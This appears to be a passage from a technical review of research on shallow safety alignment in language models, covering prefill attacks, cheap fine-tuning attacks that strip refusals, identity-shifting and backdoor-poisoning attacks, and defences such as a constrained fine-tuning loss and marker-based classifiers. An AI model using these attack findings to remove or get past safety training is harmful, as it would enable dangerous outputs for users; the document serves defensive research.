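A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent internally that the text is harmful. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paused models partway through their answers and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activity at that marker to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. Activity at the last token the model had written was much less predictive.

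Their explanation is that safety training has concentrated the decision to refuse around this marker, because refusals always come right after it. Inserting it again recreates the one position where a shallowly aligned model is good at refusing. The defence therefore relies on shallow alignment and doesn't try to deepen it.

The simpler version of the defence needs no training. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer, inserts the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to at least 90% at every depth tested. The other version runs the classifier at each check. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, it stopped at least 99.7% of the harmful answers after 500 tokens and flagged 0.4% of the XSTest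 requests.

Those near-perfect scores may somewhat overstate how well the classifier detects harmful content. The harmful answers used to train it and the openings used in the prefilling tests both came from a GPT model whose refusals Zhang and colleagues had removed, so the classifier could partly have learned to recognise that model's style. The attacks on the request are a better check because the model under attack writes the harmful answer itself. The classifier kept the average success rate of these attacks at 2.0% on Gemma-2 and 1.5% on Llama-2, so it does seem to detect harmful content as well.

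The defence works only where a company controls the software that runs the model, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the checks out.

### Weakness at other positions

Recovery examples teach the model to correct a bad start, but Lyu and colleagues had already shown, by inserting harmful passages into refusals, that problems can also begin later in an answer. Park and Kim (2026) generalize this in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*. They found that a short insertion at any step of an answer can substantially change how safe the rest is, and they treat shallow alignment as a special case.

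Park and Kim also examined "refusal directions", patterns of internal activity associated with refusing. How closely a model's activity matched these patterns did not predict how well it resisted insertions. This is compatible with the success of Zhang and colleagues' classifier, since information about harm can be present inside a model without much affecting what it writes next. That is why their defence relies on outside software to stop the answer.

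Another approach is to change where the model decides. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before a token that commits it to a decision. The KL divergence between the aligned model and an unaligned counterpart is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Safety then no longer depends on a short refusal prefix. But as with the original curve for Llama-2, the fading leaves open whether the model would recover from a wrong decision.

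### Who can still prefill an answer

Companies that run their own models can act more directly by stopping customers from writing the start of the answer. As late as July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to developers as a "powerful technique" for skipping introductions and enforcing formats. Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, says that models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests that end with a partly written answer. Earlier models still accept them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which the guide lists as current.

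Anthropic says it made the change because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It doesn't present the change as a safety measure. It lists getting around unnecessary refusals as one of the old uses, and now recommends clear instructions in the request instead. The change still blocks the most direct way past the first tokens, but it doesn't stop attacks that use suffixes or rewritten requests.

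Developers of open models cannot impose such a rule, because whoever runs the model controls the text it continues. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that prefilling worked on all 50 open models they tested, and that larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

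## Why a few fine-tuning examples undo safety, and a loss that protects the first tokens

Blocking prefilled answers doesn't help against someone who can retrain the model, because a handful of examples can teach it to write the harmful opening by itself. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request, including ones that weren't in the training examples.

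Removing the safety training from larger models costs more, though still very little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model for under $200 of computing. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a much larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in which fine-tuning cost less than $500. About ten hours of work cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5%.

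In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction datasets also weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. A good explanation of fine-tuning attacks should therefore cover both why so few harmful examples are enough to undo safety and why harmless ones weaken it.

### Where the model changes first

To study the attack, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They recorded the loss and gradient size at each token position in the answers. They also measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original aligned model at each position, using the fine-tuned model's answers to the HEx-PHI requests. All three were largest at the first few tokens.

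The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two gradient steps (updates of the model's parameters), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used a batch of 64 examples, so six steps made fewer than four passes through the data.

Shallow alignment would explain why fine-tuning undoes safety so quickly. The aligned model gives the first tokens of a harmful answer very low probability, so the fine-tuning gradients are largest there. The attacker only has to reverse a change that safety training made at a few positions.

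The curves show where the model changed most, but not that those changes removed its safety, since later positions changed too. A better test is to hold the first tokens roughly fixed, let the rest of the answer train freely, and see whether the model still refuses.

### Why harmless data can do damage

Qi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two harmless datasets: SAMSum, which trains a model to summarise conversations, and SQL Create Context, which trains it to turn questions into database queries. The gradients were again largest at the start of the answer.

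According to Qi and colleagues, aligned models become very confident in stock openings for ordinary requests, such as saying they are happy to help. The fine-tuning examples omit these openings and begin directly with the summary or the query. This mismatch produces large updates at the first tokens. They suggest that these updates also disrupt refusal prefixes, which occupy the same positions.

Nearly all the damage to safety came at the start of fine-tuning, when the gradients on the first tokens were largest. On SAMSum, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after 10 steps and 25.5% after the full run of more than 600 steps (the paper's main results put the full run at 23.4%). On the database task, it was 13.6% after 10 steps and 14.9% at the end.

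*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect in a newer model. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. A version first given extra safety training on about 10,000 examples started at 0% but still rose to 59.6%.

However, this training was fairly rough. Besides weakening the original model's refusals, it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, the attack success rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

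Guo and colleagues also examined the fine-tuned model's internal activity just before it wrote its first token. The signal for refusing was still present, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. When they replaced the final layer's activity at that position with activity from the aligned model, they restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal.

Starting the model's answer with an apology had a similar effect. It cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for the heavily safety-trained version, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for a version with just 256 extra safety examples. Fine-tuning seems to have mostly changed how these models start an answer, while leaving much of their ability to continue a refusal intact.

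If so, refusals should also be easy to restore, and two studies support this. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to return the attack success rate to 0% after the 100-example training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety at One Shot* that a single example brought full recovery, even after harmful fine-tuning.

### How the constrained loss works

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for each token $y_t$ of an example answer. Qi and colleagues replace this with

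$$\ell_t = -\frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and $\beta_t > 0$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$.

Write $\Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}} - \log \pi_\theta$ for the gap between the two models on that token. Because $-\log \sigma(-z) = \log(1+e^z)$, the loss equals $\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log(1+e^{\beta_t \Delta_t})$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta_t$ is $2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)$. Only the $-\log \pi_\theta$ part of $\Delta_t$ depends on the parameters being trained, so

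$$\nabla \ell_t = w_t \times (-\nabla \log \pi_\theta), \qquad w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t(\log \pi_{\text{aligned}} - \log \pi_\theta)\big) = \frac{2}{1 + (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{aligned}})^{\beta_t}}$$

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight. The weight is 1 when the fine-tuned and aligned models give the token the same probability, and it shrinks as fine-tuning raises that probability above the aligned model's. The table shows the weight for an example in which the aligned model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and fine-tuning raises it.

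| New probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (unchanged) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.000008 |

Once a token is ten times as likely as it was before fine-tuning, training on it has almost stopped at β = 2 but continues almost normally at β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

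The loss keeps falling as the example token becomes more probable, though more and more slowly. Because it never penalizes an increase, it does not push the probability back down if one large update raises it too far.

Qi and colleagues prove that as β grows, the loss approaches $2\max(\Delta_t, 0)$, averaged over the data, and that this limit is zero only if the fine-tuned model's probabilities exactly match the aligned model's. But the theorem assumes that the data can contain every token in the vocabulary after each context. Zero loss then requires that no token become less probable than it was in the aligned model, and since probabilities sum to one, none can become more probable either.

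Real fine-tuning data usually has a single next token for each context. Fine-tuning can raise that token's probability at the expense of all the others, including the token that starts a refusal, while the limiting loss stays at zero. The loss is also computed only on requests in the fine-tuning data, so with a harmless dataset it protects refusals indirectly at best.

### Results

Qi and colleagues tested the loss on the harmful-example attack and two others. In identity shifting, the examples train the model to adopt a completely obedient persona. In backdoor poisoning, the examples train the model to keep refusing harmful requests unless they contain a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues also tried harmless datasets, including GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat in the middle columns and its accuracy after training on GSM8K in the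 last column.

| Loss | Harmful examples | Identity shifting | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 79.5% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 at every token | 86.2% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 at every token | 7.2% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 at every token | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Stronger at the first five tokens | 4.6% | 8.1% | 37.4% |

The loss only weakly constrained training on most of each harmful answer, yet the model still refused nearly all direct requests. This is the paper's best evidence that the first tokens decide the outcome of a fine-tuning attack. Gemma gave similar results, and attack success rates fell from 81.6% to 1.9% on harmful examples and from 83.6% to 9.1% on identity shifting.

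A strong constraint on every token (β = 2) was slightly safer, but it left Llama solving far fewer GSM8K problems than the 25.5% it had solved before fine-tuning. Even the recommended setting lost about a quarter of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning produced on GSM8K. On SAMSum and the database task, it scored less than two points below ordinary fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues don't report a run with the strong constraint on five later tokens, which would have tested the role of position more directly. They also tested only direct requests. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers with only the first five tokens protected would probably still continue a prefilled harmful answer, so the loss preserves shallow safety without making it deeper.

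### How much depends on a gradual start

The results above for the constrained loss also rely on warmup, the common practice of starting training with very small updates and building up to full size, here over the first 10 steps. The weight starts at exactly 1, so the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Without warmup, that update is full size and can break the alignment before the constraint has any effect. Qi and colleagues tested the loss and the warmup separately on Llama.

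| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary + warmup | Constrained | Constrained + warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, with secret phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that warmup helps but that most of the improvement comes from the constrained loss. This holds for harmful examples and the backdoor. For identity shifting, neither works well alone, but the two work well together. On SAMSum, warmup produces nearly all of the improvement, and the constrained loss does almost nothing without it.

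So for harmless data, a standard precaution may be most of the protection a developer needs. This also supports the explanation that large early updates cause the damage. Making those updates smaller prevented most of it on both harmless datasets, even though training then continued at full strength. Gemma barely lost any safety on harmless data (its attack success rate after SAMSum was 2.0%), perhaps partly because Qi and colleagues trained it with updates a quarter the size of Llama's.

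### Recovery training is not a substitute

The augmented model, which had learned to refuse even after a harmful opening, stayed mostly safe when fine-tuned on harmless data, with an attack success rate of 2.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum. Deliberate attacks succeeded far more often, at 55.2% for harmful examples, 53.9% for identity shifting and 80.0% for the backdoor attack.

Harmful examples train the model on complete harmful answers, which directly opposes what it learned from the recovery examples. Adding the constrained loss and warmup brought the figures down to 5.2%, 3.0% and 12.7%. The same loss did about as well on the original model, so deepening the alignment added little once the first tokens were protected.

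### Who can use the loss, and how well it holds up

The constrained loss works only if the defender runs the training. Qi and colleagues propose it for services like OpenAI's, where customers upload examples and the company does the fine-tuning. Someone who has downloaded a model can use the ordinary loss instead. As Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, a developer can't recall an open model once it is released.

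The constrained loss can fail even when the provider controls fine-tuning. *Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) reports an attack that succeeded 92.1% of the time against Llama-2-7B with this loss active.

The constrained loss also did poorly in a later test on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 mathematics problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 94.5% with the ordinary loss and 80.0% with the constrained one. The constrained model also did not improve at mathematics, scoring 56.6% before training and 56.0% after. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did learn with the constrained loss but gained little protection, with an attack success rate of 78.5%.

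This may not be a fair test of the constrained loss. Wang and colleagues used LoRA with batches of two examples, and the training settings they list don't mention warmup, which the loss depends on heavily. Still, a provider would want a defence that is less sensitive to these settings.

### Protecting certain words at any position

Wang and colleagues propose constraining particular tokens wherever they occur in the answer. They compared Qwen's aligned and base models on safe answers to harmful questions and identified the 50 tokens whose probability increased most with alignment, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens did not help.

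During fine-tuning, their method penalises the model when its probabilities for these tokens drift from the aligned model's. In the mathematics experiment on Qwen, this gave an attack success rate of 29.5% and an accuracy of 80.9%, close to the 81.7% from ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1, the attack success rate fell to zero.

The choice of tokens explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, using a dataset of news articles. A penalty on the whole vocabulary left the HarmBench success rate at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens gave 69.0%, and weighting them by importance gave 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference to partly use the aligned model's predictions when given only the answer so far, without the request.

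That step addresses a problem that shallow alignment creates for any defence of this kind. Partway through a harmful training example, the aligned model tends to continue the harmful answer, so it is a poor guide to safe behaviour. Qi and colleagues' loss uses the same kind of reference, which is most reliable at the first token, before any harmful text has appeared.

### An explanation from the geometry of the weights

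Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety without referring to token positions. They treat fine-tuning as movement through the space of possible parameter settings. They argue that safety is sensitive to movement in only a few of the billions of directions in this space. An unrelated task should almost never push the model in one of those directions, so the observed damage is puzzling.

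Their answer is that the path bends. The direction of training changes as the model moves, and it can curve towards the sensitive directions even if it started out almost at right angles to them. If $t$ is training time, $\gamma$ the strength of the bending and $\varepsilon$ the initial push in the sensitive directions, the drift, scaled by how sensitive those directions are, is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

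The loss of safety grows with the square of this drift, and so with the fourth power of time when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16. This holds only early in training, and only if the bending points towards the sensitive directions.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of this on two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Sensitivity to safety was indeed concentrated in a few directions. A score for how far fine-tuning had moved the model along those directions separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but it failed on one dataset and had no clear relationship to harm under LoRA. They calculated the score from the final change in the weights, so it can't show whether the path curved during fine-tuning, and measuring the curvature directly would have taken too much compute.

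Both explanations could be true, since the sensitive directions may largely be the ones that control how an answer begins. Guo and colleagues' results suggest this, because they also found sensitivity concentrated in a few directions, and the changes they traced inside the model were at the first token.

The SAMSum results are harder to explain by gradual drift. If the path inevitably curved towards unsafe settings, a gentler start should only delay the damage, but 10 steps of warmup prevented most of it over a run of more than 600. Guo and colleagues' LoRA experiment looks more like drift, with little harm after 100 examples and a lot after 5,000. Harmless fine-tuning may well damage safety both in the first steps and through gradual drift, and warmup would prevent only the early damage.
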